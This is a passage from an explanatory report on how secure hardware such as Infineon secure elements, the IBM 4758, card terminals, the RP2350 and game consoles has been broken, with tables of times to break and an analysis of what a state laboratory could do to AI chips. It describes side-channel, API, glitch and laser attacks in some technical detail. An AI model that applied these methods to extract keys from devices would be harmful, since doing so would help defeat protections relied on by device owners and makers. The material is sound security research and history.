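The quotients are 3, 1 and 4. An attacker who knows only these can work backwards from the final remainder of 1. The last line gives 4 × 1 = 4, the one before it gives 1 × 4 + 1 = 5, and the first gives 3 × 5 + 4 = 19. The attacker has now recovered k = 5, and with it the private key.

On Infineon's chips, the time each step took depended on the numbers in it, and Roche could tell from the chip's electromagnetic radiation when each step began and ended. The timings gave only partial information about each quotient, but enough to narrow down the possibilities. Infineon had tried to prevent this by first multiplying k by a random number, or mask, but the mask was so short that a computer could try every possible value.

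The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey, Roche used an oscilloscope that cost another €30,000, but he was confident that the cheaper one would have done. An attacker has to open the plastic case, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes, and then needs a few minutes of recordings. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours, and Roche thought more engineering could reduce that to under an hour. Each login key on the device needs its own recordings. In 2021 Roche and his colleagues had needed about ten hours of access for a similar attack on Google's Titan Security Key. (Despite its name, that product contained a chip from another maker, NXP, and has little to do with the Titan M.)

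Finding the flaw took much longer than using it. The project lasted two years, with long breaks, and Roche abandoned it once. He made progress because he found a cheap smartcard with a similar Infineon chip that let him load keys he chose, so he could compare the signals with answers he already knew. A team at the security company NCC Group later tried to repeat the attack in two weeks. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the team made its own probe from a short piece of cable and captured the same signals, but ran out of time before it could recover a key.

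The flaw had been in Infineon's products for about 14 years. In that time the affected chips and software passed about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, at its two highest levels of resistance to attack. The laboratories that did the evaluations could read the source code, which Roche could not.

Many of those 80 evaluations covered new versions of the same chip with the same software, so they were not 80 independent searches for the flaw. A laboratory that has approved a routine several times has little reason to spend two years on it. A certificate shows that competent people tried a range of known attacks for a limited time and that none succeeded easily enough to fail the product. This testing excludes many bad designs but can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought to try. Roche had found no earlier side-channel attack on this form of Euclid's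 algorithm, and one published paper had described that form as safe. He still recommends using an affected device over one without a secure element.

A certificate covers a particular combination of chip and software. Large card makers often write their own cryptographic software. Germany's certification authority, the BSI, told heise online that German identity documents were safe because they did not combine Infineon's chips with Infineon's library (*Yubikey cloning attack*). YubiKeys made since May 2024 use different software and are also safe, but owners can't update the older ones.

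heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) later issued new certificates for three Infineon computer security chips with corrected software. The BSI acknowledged that some affected products could not be updated and that their operators would have to manage the risk. The BSI (2026) has since certified another chip family on Roche's list at the top level of resistance to attack, the same level that the flawed chips held.

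## Which hardware has resisted physical attack, and why?

Certification did not catch Infineon's flaw, but the IBM 4758, the first device certified at the US government's highest level of tamper resistance, has a much better record. It is a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed unit that plugs into a larger computer and that banks use to process PINs. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes it as built to resist an adversary with direct physical access.

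Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005. In *Tamper Resistance* he writes that they "never figured out how to attack the hardware". As of 2020, every successful attack he knew of on a high-end module had exploited logical flaws. Nobody appears to have publicly reported extracting keys from a 4758 or its successors by physical means.

### How the 4758 protects its keys

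HSMs keep their keys in static RAM, which loses its contents without power. In early modules the power ran through switches in the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys. Attackers could drill through the case instead, so makers added light sensors and later set the electronics in epoxy. But someone left alone with the module for a few minutes could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and put a probe on a chip. With common ciphers, recording a single bit of the data at each step of the calculation is enough to recover the key.

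In the mid-1980s, IBM wound fine wire around the electronics of a system that preceded the 4758, so that cutting into the epoxy would break the wire and erase the keys. An attacker can defeat this by slowly sandblasting the epoxy until the wires show, then connecting a bypass around the part to be cut. The 4758 instead has a plastic sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors. The sheet and the material around it are chemically similar, so an attacker has trouble finding the conductors and is likely to break them when removing the material.

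The other sensors detect attempts to make the memory keep its contents. Static RAM can hold data without power for several seconds below about −20°C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could freeze a module, cut through the mesh and move the memory chips to a test rig. X-rays can also fix data in place in memory. The 4758 therefore erases its keys if it gets too cold or detects radiation. Aluminium shielding and a power filter reduce side channels, and the shielding sits inside the mesh so that an attacker can't cut a slot in it to use as an antenna.

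Memory can also retain a key after losing power if the key has stayed in one place too long. In one security module that had used the same master keys for years, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values at power-up, which was enough to recover the keys. Bond and Clayton (2001), in *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, explain that designers try to prevent this by constantly moving the data around.

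Erasing the keys after a failed attack makes unreliable attacks much less useful. Suppose a method of cutting through the mesh works one time in 20. If failures had no consequences, an attacker would need 20 tries on average. When a failure erases the keys, the attacker has one try with a 5% chance of success, and can improve those odds only by practising on other modules. The drawback for the bank is that false alarms can erase the keys too. Cold may trigger one during shipping, since aircraft holds can reach −40°C, and Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that were dead on arrival.

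### Getting the keys out with valid commands

In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, at Cambridge, extracted keys from a 4758 without opening it. They used the commands of IBM's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA). To install a key at a branch, two bank officers each typed in one part, so neither knew the whole key. The module then combined the parts with XOR. It would export a key only after encrypting it with another key, so Bond and Clayton needed an export key whose value they knew.

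Most of the target keys were for triple DES, which applies the DES cipher three times and has too many possible keys to search. A single DES key has 56 bits, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values, which was still a lot for a cheap machine to search in 2001. But the module accepted triple-DES keys with two identical halves, which are no stronger than single DES keys, and it would export strong keys encrypted under these weak ones.

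Bond and Clayton also found a way to search for many keys at once. They had the module create an unknown key, combine it with each number from 0 to 16,383, and encrypt a zero with each result. Their own machine then tried DES keys one after another, comparing each encrypted zero with all 16,384 results. Finding any one match takes about

2⁵⁶ / 2¹⁴ = 2⁴², or 4.4 trillion tries

on average. With average luck this took about 25 hours on a $995 circuit board, whereas finding one particular key would have taken more than twenty years. The match also showed which number the module had mixed in, and removing that number gave the original key.

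The first key Bond and Clayton found could only encrypt data. They needed it because the module would not encrypt a zero with an export key, but would encrypt this first key, whose value they now knew. A second search then gave them an export key. The attack required 20 minutes with the module, about two days of computing and one employee's permission to combine key parts. The CCA's designers had meant such operations to require at least two people. IBM released a corrected version in February 2002.

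The mesh could not have helped, because every command was valid. Finextra's *Students crack bank security systems* reported that a US agency had validated the physical security of such devices but not their software. The 4758's designers had mathematically proved properties of its operating system, but the flaws were in the banking program running on it. Anderson attributes these flaws largely to compatibility with older equipment. Banks also kept needing new commands for new payment services, and each addition could create another flaw.

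Other makers had similar trouble. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a buffer overflow in a Gemalto HSM by feeding faulty inputs to an emulator that came with the developer's kit. The attack also worked on a real module, where they could install their own firmware and download all the secrets. Because they could search for the flaw on the emulator, their failed attempts didn't risk making a real module erase its secrets.

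### Weaker enclosures

Card terminals also need to protect secrets from the people around them, but shops can't afford a 4758 at every till. For *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two models widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. Both had passed a Visa evaluation, which makers could do in several ways, such as by showing that inserting a PIN-stealing bug would cost over $25,000 or take more than ten hours.

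The Ingenico had a tamper switch, a sensor mesh covering a whole layer of its circuit board, and contacts that detected removal of the keypad. But a compartment for optional cards gave access to the line between the customer's bank card and the terminal. That line carried the card details and PIN unencrypted, and a bent paperclip was enough to tap it. On the Dione, a needle inserted through the back could tap the equivalent line. The researchers repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC without setting off the tamper detection.

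The sensors mostly worked as intended, and both terminals protected cryptographic keys fairly well. The attack bypassed this protection because the designers had left customers' data outside it. Drimer and colleagues blame incentives, since merchants chose terminals from a list approved by the banks, while customers often had to bear the losses from fraud.

Later work has also weakened confidence in wires set in epoxy. In 2018 Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose the chip of a Vasco Digipass 270, a login device, while the device's battery kept the chip running. Anderson concludes that a decent laboratory can attack live circuits behind such wires. This does not show that the 4758's much denser mesh would fail.

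Researchers have proposed many new sensors, including ones that detect a probe by measuring a circuit's electrical impedance or reflected signals. It is hard to tell whether these are better than older sensors. Harrison and colleagues found few papers that measured how much a realistic attack disturbs the circuit, and no comprehensive study of how readings vary with the environment or between manufactured units. Most designers also use different sample attacks from one another to test their sensors. A sensor that catches a crude probe may miss a finer one, and making it more sensitive may cause it to erase the keys in hot weather.

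### An open invitation to break a chip

The number of people who tried to break a device and failed is usually unknown. The RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar, is a rare exception. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of cheap computers, launched it in August 2024 and within days invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to read a 128-bit secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. The RP2350 had signed boot software, glitch detectors and a coprocessor that added random delays and checked important steps.

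Raspberry Pi first offered $10,000 to anyone who could break its RP2350 chip within a month. Nobody claimed the prize, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Aedan Cullen presented a successful attack in a conference talk on 27 December, less than five months after the launch (Tom's Hardware, *It looks like the Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge has been beaten*). In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four valid entries, each of which won the full $20,000. It also described an attack by Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip.

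| Attacker | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting the memory's power supply | Reopened the debugging port |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch during a reboot command | Ran unsigned code |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse before the signature check | Passed off unsigned software as signed |
| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | Left the secret's memory unlocked |
| IOActive | Imaging the memory with an ion beam | Read bits in combined pairs |

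Cullen's attack exploited a safety check. While starting up, the chip reads its security settings from memory, along with a known "guard" value that should come out wrong if the power fails. When Cullen cut the power just after a guard reading, the memory kept returning the guard value. The check passed, and the chip used the guard value as its security settings. Those bits happened to turn debugging on.

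The glitch detectors failed for different reasons. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers had calibrated them for a 150 MHz clock, but the USB boot software that Muench attacked runs more slowly. Hextree's electromagnetic pulses affected only a small area, away from where the detectors take measurements. Courdesses used light for the same purpose, with a laser system he built himself on a limited budget. His account of the project, *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025), includes manufacturing files for copying the system.

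IOActive's method did not need a running chip. It revealed whether at least one of two neighbouring bits was 1, but not which. A designer can counter this by storing every 0 as 01 and every 1 as 10, so that all pairs look the same. IOActive expects that a more laborious version of its method could tell the two bits apart.

Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults and the cost of laser attacks. In July 2025 it released a revised chip, the A4. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the A4 fixed the flaws behind the first four attacks in the table but not IOActive's. The company stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock.

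The A4 resisted attack for about fourteen months. In September 2026, *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* described how Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, had recovered a test secret from an A4 chip. The chip stores eight copies of its "debugging disabled" setting, but a single register can override the setting while the chip is running. Plin (2026) explains in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* how he found that register and changed it with a laser.

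Transistors give off faint infrared light when they switch. Plin, an intern at Ledger, made the chip switch different bits of the register on and off, photographed it through the back and subtracted one set of images from another. Each comparison used 200 pairs of 100-second exposures, which took about 11 hours. With the images as a guide, he had to scan only 0.006% of the chip's logic area to find two spots where the laser turned debugging on.

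The chip's software still blocked access to the secret during a normal start, so Plin used a recovery mode that stops the chip before this software runs. Once he had found the right settings, restoring debugging access took as little as five seconds. Software can't fully prevent the attack, but the equipment cost about $250,000 and an attacker has to cut open each chip's package.

The RP2350's AES encryption routine, which splits sensitive values into random pieces, has held up better. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on it. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reported no winner after almost six months. The company then made the task easier by removing the random ordering of operations and the timing variations, and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. It does not appear to have announced a winner since.

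### Strength or lack of trying?

A skilled university group spent years trying to attack the 4758, which is better evidence of its strength than an absence of reported breaks. But this was only one group, and criminals had little reason to learn how to cut through a mesh when they had easier options. Anderson describes managers who gave both parts of a master key to the maintenance engineer to save themselves trouble. At one bank, a dishonest engineer got staff to type the parts into a laptop that recorded them.

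The AES routine has had a public prize with a known start date. The same sum drew four successful entries to the first challenge, which weakens one reader's objection that the bounty was "way too low" to attract the right people. The routine may instead have resisted attack because it does one small job, whereas the first contestants could look for mistakes anywhere in the chip's start-up process. The 4758's hardware also has a narrow task, and its keys became vulnerable through a banking program with many commands. The original Xbox One's boot ROM was small too, but a lack of interest did much to help it survive for twelve years.

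A designer can copy some of the 4758's advantages, such as the battery-powered sensors and the erasure of keys. Others come from how it is sold and used. HSMs are expensive and sell in small numbers, so few hobbyists get one to practise on, and banks keep them in supervised rooms. The Cambridge group worked without such supervision and still failed, which is the best public evidence that a tamper-responding enclosure can withstand a determined owner. It is much weaker evidence that one can withstand an owner with a large budget and many units to practise on.

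## What do the times to break show when compared?

Hobbyists took seven weeks to get free channels from one BSkyB card, while the flaw in Infineon's secure elements went publicly unnoticed for about fourteen years. Comparing these times requires a rule for what counts as a break, because most of these devices failed several times and in different ways.

In the table below, a break is the first public demonstration that a device's main protection has failed. For a console, this means control of the whole machine's kernel or hypervisor. Altered disc drives and attacks confined to one app or virtual machine don't count. For a pay-TV card, it means unpaid viewing, and for a disc or video link, it means access to the protected films. For a phone, it means getting past the limit on passcode guesses or reading keys that the security chip protects. For other chips, it means extracting a secret. A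 break still counts if the maker later fixed the flaw. For unbroken devices, the interval runs to 5 December 2026.

| Device | First sale | First public break | Interval | Attack | Attackers | Cost of repeating | Did renewal work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSkyB 09 card | 18 May 1994 | July 1994 | 7 weeks | False activation orders | Hobbyists | PC program | Partly, with new cards |
| DVD (CSS) | Late 1996 | 1999 | 2–3 years | Software, weak cipher | Small group | Free program | No |
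| DirecTV H card | Late 1996 | About early 1997 | Months | Rewriting the card | Commercial pirates | Card writer | Briefly |
| DirecTV HU card | About early 1999 | By January 2001 | Up to about 2 years | Unknown | Commercial pirates | Unknown | Unclear |
| HDCP 1 | 2000 (licensing) | September 2010 | 10 years | Extracted keys, then algebra | 3 people | Nothing | No |
| Xbox | 15 November 2001 | June 2002 | 6½ months | Board-level | 1 person | Cheap modchip | No |
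| Xbox 360 | 22 November 2005 | 30 December 2006 | 13 months | Software | Unknown | Altered game disc | Partly |
| HD DVD and Blu-ray (AACS) | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 10 months | Key from a software player | 1 person | Nothing | Briefly |
| PlayStation 3 | 11 November 2006 | January 2010 | 3 years 2 months | Glitch | 1 person | Opening the console | Until August 2010 |
| Infineon secure elements | About 2010 | 3 September 2024 | About 14 years | Side channel | 1 person | €10,000 of equipment, about a day | Mostly in new products |
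| iPhone 5c | September 2013 | September 2016 | 3 years | Board-level | 1 person | Up to 42 hours for four digits | In new models |
| PlayStation 4 | 15 November 2013 | December 2015 | 2 years 1 month | Software | 1 group | Console with old software | Yes, if updated |
| Xbox One | 22 November 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years | Glitch | 1 person | Soldering, up to 30 minutes | In new models |
| Ultra HD Blu-ray (AACS 2) | 2015–16 | About a year later | About 1 year | Unknown | Unknown | Copying program | Briefly |
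| Switch | 3 March 2017 | February 2018 | 11 months | Boot ROM bug | Several groups | Cable and cheap part | In new consoles |
| Pixel 3 (Titan M) | 2018 | August 2022 | Almost 4 years | Software | Company team | Access to the chip's commands | Yes |
| iPhone 12 passcode limit | Autumn 2020 | None known | 6 years so far | – | – | – | – |
| PlayStation 5 | 12 November 2020 | October 2022 | 23 months | Software | Hobbyists | Console with old software | Yes, until the next bug |
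| RP2350 | August 2024 | 27 December 2024 | Under 5 months | Glitch | 1 person | Glitching equipment | In new chips |
| Switch 2 | 5 June 2025 | None known | 18 months so far | – | – | – | – |
| RP2350 A4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months | Laser | 1 person in a company laboratory | $250,000 of equipment | Not yet |
| RP2350 AES routine | July 2025 (prize) | None known | 17 months so far | – | – | – | – |

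The BSkyB interval starts when the company switched on the card's new formula. The table leaves out products with no reliable date for the first sale or the first break, such as BSkyB's later cards.

### How much the rule matters

Headlines follow no fixed rule for when to call a console hacked. Racinowska's *Switch 2 has been hacked on day 1* describes a launch-day exploit as a tiny crack, not a full jailbreak. The jailbreak of October 2026 went further but still did not fully compromise the console, so the Switch 2 counts as unbroken here. When the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys leaked, HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* called the console "essentially" cracked, while Notebookcheck noted that the keys did not allow an immediate jailbreak.

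A stricter rule would count only breaks that no update can repair on consoles already sold. The Xbox 360's time to break then grows from 13 months to five years and nine months, because the first break that counts is the reset glitch GliGli published. The PlayStation 3's grows to just over four years. The PlayStation 4 counts as unbroken after 13 years, since its root of trust has no widely documented public break, according to sergioprado.blog's *Breaking the console*. Excluding the Switch 2, the median for the seven consoles rises from 23 months to 69. Neither rule is wrong, but anyone quoting a typical time to break should say which one they used.

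### Does locking out Linux bring in the pirates?

Michael Steil of the Xbox Linux Project made a similar comparison for a talk at the 2007 Chaos Communication Congress and updated it in 2010. He also recorded why the first hackers attacked each device. "Homebrew" means programs that hobbyists write for a device without the maker's permission.

| Device | Year | Time to hack | Hacked for |
|---|---|---|---|
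| d-box 2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | 3 months | Linux |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| iPod | 2001 | Under 12 months | Linux |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | Homebrew |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | Piracy, homebrew |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |
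| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | Homebrew, use with other phone networks |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | Homebrew |

Steil gave no exact dates, and some of his figures differ from those in the first table. He put the PlayStation 3 at four years because he thought Hotz's attack had not led to a working hack.

Stronger security generally went with longer survival in Steil's table, but he noted two exceptions. The GameCube had weak security and still lasted a year, because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. He argued that the PlayStation 3 lasted because Sony let owners install Linux. In his view, the people skilled enough to break a console mostly want to run Linux or homebrew. If the maker locks them out, they break the protection, and pirates then use their work. He even claimed that the PlayStation 3 would never have been hacked if Sony had kept Linux.

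Critics replied that pirates had plenty of motivation of their own, and that some hackers said they were interested in homebrew to protect themselves from lawsuits. Steil's table leaves out the early attacks on the Xbox 360's disc drives. These attacks support the critics' view, because the only thing they directly allowed was playing copied games.

The PlayStation 3's history fits Steil's argument fairly well. For almost three years every model could run Linux, and nobody publicly broke the console. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without Linux, and Hotz announced his attack four months later. But the USB device that first let the console run copied games, in August 2010, was a commercial product. Steil called this the first time a company had been first to hack a system.

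Later consoles give Steil's account mixed support. For both the PlayStation 4 and the Switch, the first public sign that hackers had broken the console was Linux running on it. The Switch ran Linux in February 2018, according to Warren's *Nintendo's Switch can be hacked to run custom apps and games*, two months before anyone published the flaw. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* explains that the group was wary of releasing such details because pirates might use them. The group also feared that a modchip team might release the bug first, so pirates could evidently find such flaws themselves. Team Xecuter later broke the corrected Switch consoles, and hobbyists copied its method, the reverse of the order Steil described.

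The Xbox One's long survival fits Steil's prediction, since its owners could run their own programs, but it had other causes too. Steil's argument explains well who tends to break a console first, but it gives much less reason to think that a console will stay unbroken if it runs Linux.

### The median and its weaknesses

Nineteen of the 22 entries in the first table list a break. The times to break range from seven weeks to about 14 years, and the median is the PlayStation 5's 23 months. Hacked versions of DirecTV's HU card were appearing by January 2001, and the median would be lower if pirates broke the card well before then.

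Leaving out the three unbroken entries could make the times to break look too short, since those entries may turn out to last longest. Their present ages are only minimums. The median for all 22 entries would be about 20½ months if someone broke the Switch 2 and the AES routine tomorrow, and about 24½ months if nobody ever breaks them. The iPhone 12 has already lasted well beyond the median, so the median doesn't depend on when or whether someone breaks it. The top of the range will be unknown until all three are broken.

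The median of about two years is a rough estimate. If the 19 broken devices were a random sample of all such devices, there would be a 98% chance that the true median lies between 10 months (the fifth-shortest interval) and 38 months (the fifth-longest). This is because each device would have an even chance of falling below the true median, and 19 coin tosses produce four heads or fewer about 1% of the time, and four tails or fewer equally often.

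The real uncertainty is larger because the devices are not a random sample. The table includes only devices that somebody wrote about attacking, so it omits products that nobody bothered to attack. The times to break are also not independent, because some of the same people attacked several devices. Members of fail0verflow worked on the PlayStation 3, the PlayStation 4, the Switch and the PlayStation 5, and one of them also helped to break HDCP. Hotz attacked both the iPhone and the PlayStation 3. The table partly reflects how a few dozen people chose to spend their time, as Steil noticed with the GameCube.

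Intervals measured to the first public break are too long when someone broke the device privately before then. The FBI got into an iPhone 5c six months before Skorobogatov's public demonstration. According to fail0verflow, the Switch's boot ROM bug was so obvious that several people had found it independently before the group released its exploit. TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) mentions an apparent PlayStation 5 kernel exploit that its developer had demonstrated but not released. Public records can't show how many other people have unreleased exploits that they never demonstrated.

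Makers can also discourage attacks without improving the hardware. A jailbroken PlayStation 4 loses access to Sony's online network, which sergioprado.blog describes as a deliberate addition to the technical defences. A month before the Switch 2's launch, Nintendo changed its user agreement so that it could permanently disable a console if the owner broke the rules, according to *Switch 2 things that happened*. Such penalties matter much less to someone who buys a console only to take it apart than to someone who wants to play online.

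A product's name can cover several designs, and the Xbox One's time to break applies only to the 2013 model. When a flaw affects many models, as checkm8 affected six years of iPhones, the time to break depends on which model's launch it is counted from.

Most of these intervals date from when people did all the work by hand. The Switch 2 jailbreak took about two weeks, and TechSpot credits OpenAI's Codex with most of the hard work. The developer connected Codex to the console so that the agent could send USB inputs and receive the video output. He also attached a small device sold for flicking light switches, which pressed the power button whenever the agent crashed the console. An attacker with many such set-ups could test far more ideas than the hobbyists in the table.

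### The patterns that remain

Times to break have tended to lengthen. The median is 13 months for the nine entries first sold by 2006. For the 13 later ones, it will be between 23 months and three years, depending on whether and when those still unbroken are broken. Many early consoles had little protection to break. The original PlayStation of 1994 checked whether a disc was genuine but not what was on it, and sergioprado.blog reports that dozens of modchip designs appeared within a year of its launch.

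The improvement is uneven, however. Microsoft's consoles lasted 6½ months, 13 months and over 12 years, while Sony's last three lasted 38, 25 and 23 months. Sony's record also improves under the stricter rule, because nobody appears to have publicly taken control of the PlayStation 4's or PlayStation 5's boot ROM. Makers seem to have become better at protecting the root of trust, but attackers still regularly find bugs in the large programs that run above it. Steil found that newer devices fell faster, but many of his later entries were Apple products that attracted many hackers, who broke them within weeks.

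Attackers rarely had to defeat a cipher. Of the 19 breaks, only those of the DVD and HDCP clearly relied on weak cryptographic designs. The breaks of the PlayStation 3's signing keys and Infineon's secure elements exploited bad implementations of a sound signature scheme. Most of the others exploited ordinary software bugs, exposed signals or glitches.

Many breaks also began in a part that the designers had neglected. Harrison and colleagues surveyed attacks on circuit boards and found that most of the systems had no security design against them, or an obviously inadequate one. The only systems whose designers had tried to protect against such attacks and failed were the Xbox, the Xbox 360 and some small start-up programs that researchers had glitched. The survey therefore gives little evidence about how often a serious defence fails.

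Attackers repeatedly exploited factory and repair modes. The Switch and checkm8 flaws were both in recovery modes, and the Xbox 360's drives had a maintenance mode that let hackers rewrite them. The first Xbox would start from an external memory chip if its own flash memory appeared to be empty. Harrison and colleagues explain that Microsoft left this feature in because it made manufacturing cheaper. It also let modchip makers use far fewer wires. Manufacturers need a way into a device when its software is not yet working or has failed, and an owner attacking the device can often use it too.

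The most consistent pattern is that the second break takes far less time than the first. Gaasedelen and Roche each needed about two years to develop attacks that someone else could repeat in about a day or less. When the first attacker publishes a shared key, as happened with HDCP and AACS, the next one can use it without repeating the work.

Repeating an attack still takes a lot of work mainly when each device has its own secret and the attacker has to work on the hardware every time. Both conditions hold for Skorobogatov's attack on the iPhone 5c and the laser attack on the RP2350 A4.

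## What can a state do that console hackers and pirates could not?

Hobbyists, pirates, researchers and a company intern carried out nearly all the breaks described so far, mostly on small budgets. A state laboratory can use all their methods, and it can also buy equipment too expensive to justify for pirating games, destroy hundreds of devices, obtain the maker's own files and keep its results secret.

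### Tools for attacking the silicon

A state can buy its own focused ion beam workstation instead of renting time on one, and use it to disconnect a chip's sensors or rewire its processor. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) puts the cost of injecting faults with an ion beam at over $100,000 and calls the method impractical for most attacks that need many attempts. Those limits matter less to a state that needs only one careful edit. Smaller chip features are a more serious obstacle. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that AI chips now have features too fine for most common ion beam tools to resolve. A state could buy one of the less common tools instead.

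States are no longer the only ones who can use laser fault injection. An attacker can use a pulse of light to flip a single bit in a chosen part of the chip, timed to within nanoseconds. According to *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (2025), the flashgun in the 2002 experiments cost $30 second-hand, and a laser pointer cost another $8. The laser attack on the RP2350 A4 cost about $250,000, and researchers have used a million-dollar X-ray beam to hit one transistor.

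Voltage glitching has become even cheaper. *Highlights From Hacker Summer Camp 2025* (2025) describes Glitch.IO, an inexpensive tool that comes with ready-made "recipes" for publicly known attacks.

### Photographing a whole chip

The biggest technical difference is in reverse engineering, recovering a chip's design from the chip itself. *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix et al., 2026), a review of 187 papers, describes the usual procedure. The laboratory removes the package, usually with acid, and often cuts through one sample to measure its layers. It then strips another sample layer by layer and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. Software joins the photographs, lines up the layers and identifies the wires and transistors. The result is a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them.

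The process destroys the chip, so it does not directly give the attacker the secret. The attacker learns where a key is stored, which wires carry it and which sensors protect it, and can then attack another chip of the same design.

Photography alone can take a long time. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times for a chip 1.5 millimetres square with 130-nanometre features. At the closest magnification, each picture covers a square 20 micrometres wide, so the microscope needs 75 × 75 = 5,625 pictures. At the higher resolution, each picture takes 7 minutes 54 seconds:

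5,625 × 474 seconds = 2.67 million seconds, or almost 31 days

A large AI processor covers about 800 square millimetres, roughly 356 times as much. At the same rate, imaging one layer would take about 30 years with one microscope, but a state could buy a hundred and finish in less than four months. These times could be much shorter, because newer microscopes are faster and the attacker may need only the small area that handles keys. They could also be longer, because finer features need higher-resolution images.

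Published research is well behind the chip industry. Karadağ and colleagues found that most papers dealt with chips with features of 180 to 28 nanometres, made using processes introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered anything at 22 nanometres or below, and none covered the newest type of transistor. The Xbox One's chip, at 28 nanometres, is near the limit of what university laboratories have publicly managed.

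Semiconductor Engineering's *Hardware Trojan Detection Case Study Based On 4 Different ICs* lists Germany's federal criminal police among the institutions behind one of the better tests of that limit. One team made small changes to the layout files of four chips, and another compared the files with microscope images of the real chips to find the differences. Electronics For You reports that the second team found every change at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million groups of transistors. At 28 nanometres, a speck of dirt could hide a whole row of these groups.

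### What the work costs

The prices in this table come from different decades, without adjustment for inflation.

| Job or equipment | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Flashgun and laser pointer for random faults | $38 | – |
| Reconstructing the circuit of a 100,000-gate smartcard | $30,000 | – |
| Commercial reverse engineering of a Sky card | $105,000 | – |
| Ion beam fault injection | Over $100,000 | – |
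| Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon chip | $200,000 | Six months |
| Laser attack on the RP2350 A4 | $250,000 of equipment | Seconds per opened chip, once tuned |
| X-ray beam that can hit one transistor | About $1 million | – |
| Equipment for preparing and imaging whole chips | Several million dollars | Up to a month per layer of a tiny chip |

A university or a security company can afford most of this, and a hobbyist can rent some of it. But Karadağ and colleagues say that whole-chip imaging costs so much that its practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain checks, and that it has no broad hobbyist community like the one around software.

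The smartcard price of 30 cents a gate gives a rough estimate of the cost for larger chips. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, has 80 billion transistors, or about 20 billion gates at four transistors each. Reconstructing all of it at that rate would cost $6 billion. But most of the chip consists of memory and repeated arithmetic units, which an attacker looking for a key can ignore. Reconstructing a security processor of a million gates would cost $300,000. The rate comes from much older chips, so the true price is probably higher, though still small for a state.

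### Samples, files and people

Having many devices helps an attacker in one of two ways, depending on whether the devices share a secret. In the earlier example, an attack works one time in 20 and erases the key when it fails. If all devices hold the same key, the chance of getting it from n devices is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 95% with 59 devices. If each device has its own key, the attacker can use the extra ones only for practice. At an assumed $30,000 each, 300 AI processors for practice would cost $9 million, which an intelligence agency could afford but a hobbyist could not.

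Stolen design files can replace much of the imaging. The second team in the German study had an easier task than true reverse engineering because it had the layout to compare with the photographs. In Petrie's threat model, a state may have helped design or manufacture the chip, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

A state can recruit insiders to supply secrets that the hardware doesn't contain. In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, with cipher machines still aboard. An enemy could learn from the machines how the US Navy encrypted its messages, but the keys changed regularly. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, was already selling key lists to the Soviet Union, and he continued for years. Anyone with both the machines and the lists could read the messages. For a modern chip, the equivalent insider would be an employee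 with access to the maker's signing keys.

A state laboratory also faces little legal risk. Sony sued Hotz, an American court imprisoned Gary Bowser, and Niels Ferguson withheld his HDCP results because of a copyright statute. Karadağ and colleagues list unresolved legal constraints as one of the three main barriers to public research on chips. A government working on its own territory can ignore a foreign maker's lawsuit, and it may be able to order a domestic maker to help.

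Finally, a state can keep a flaw secret and use it for years. Hobbyists usually publish what they find, so the maker learns what to fix.

### What leaked documents show

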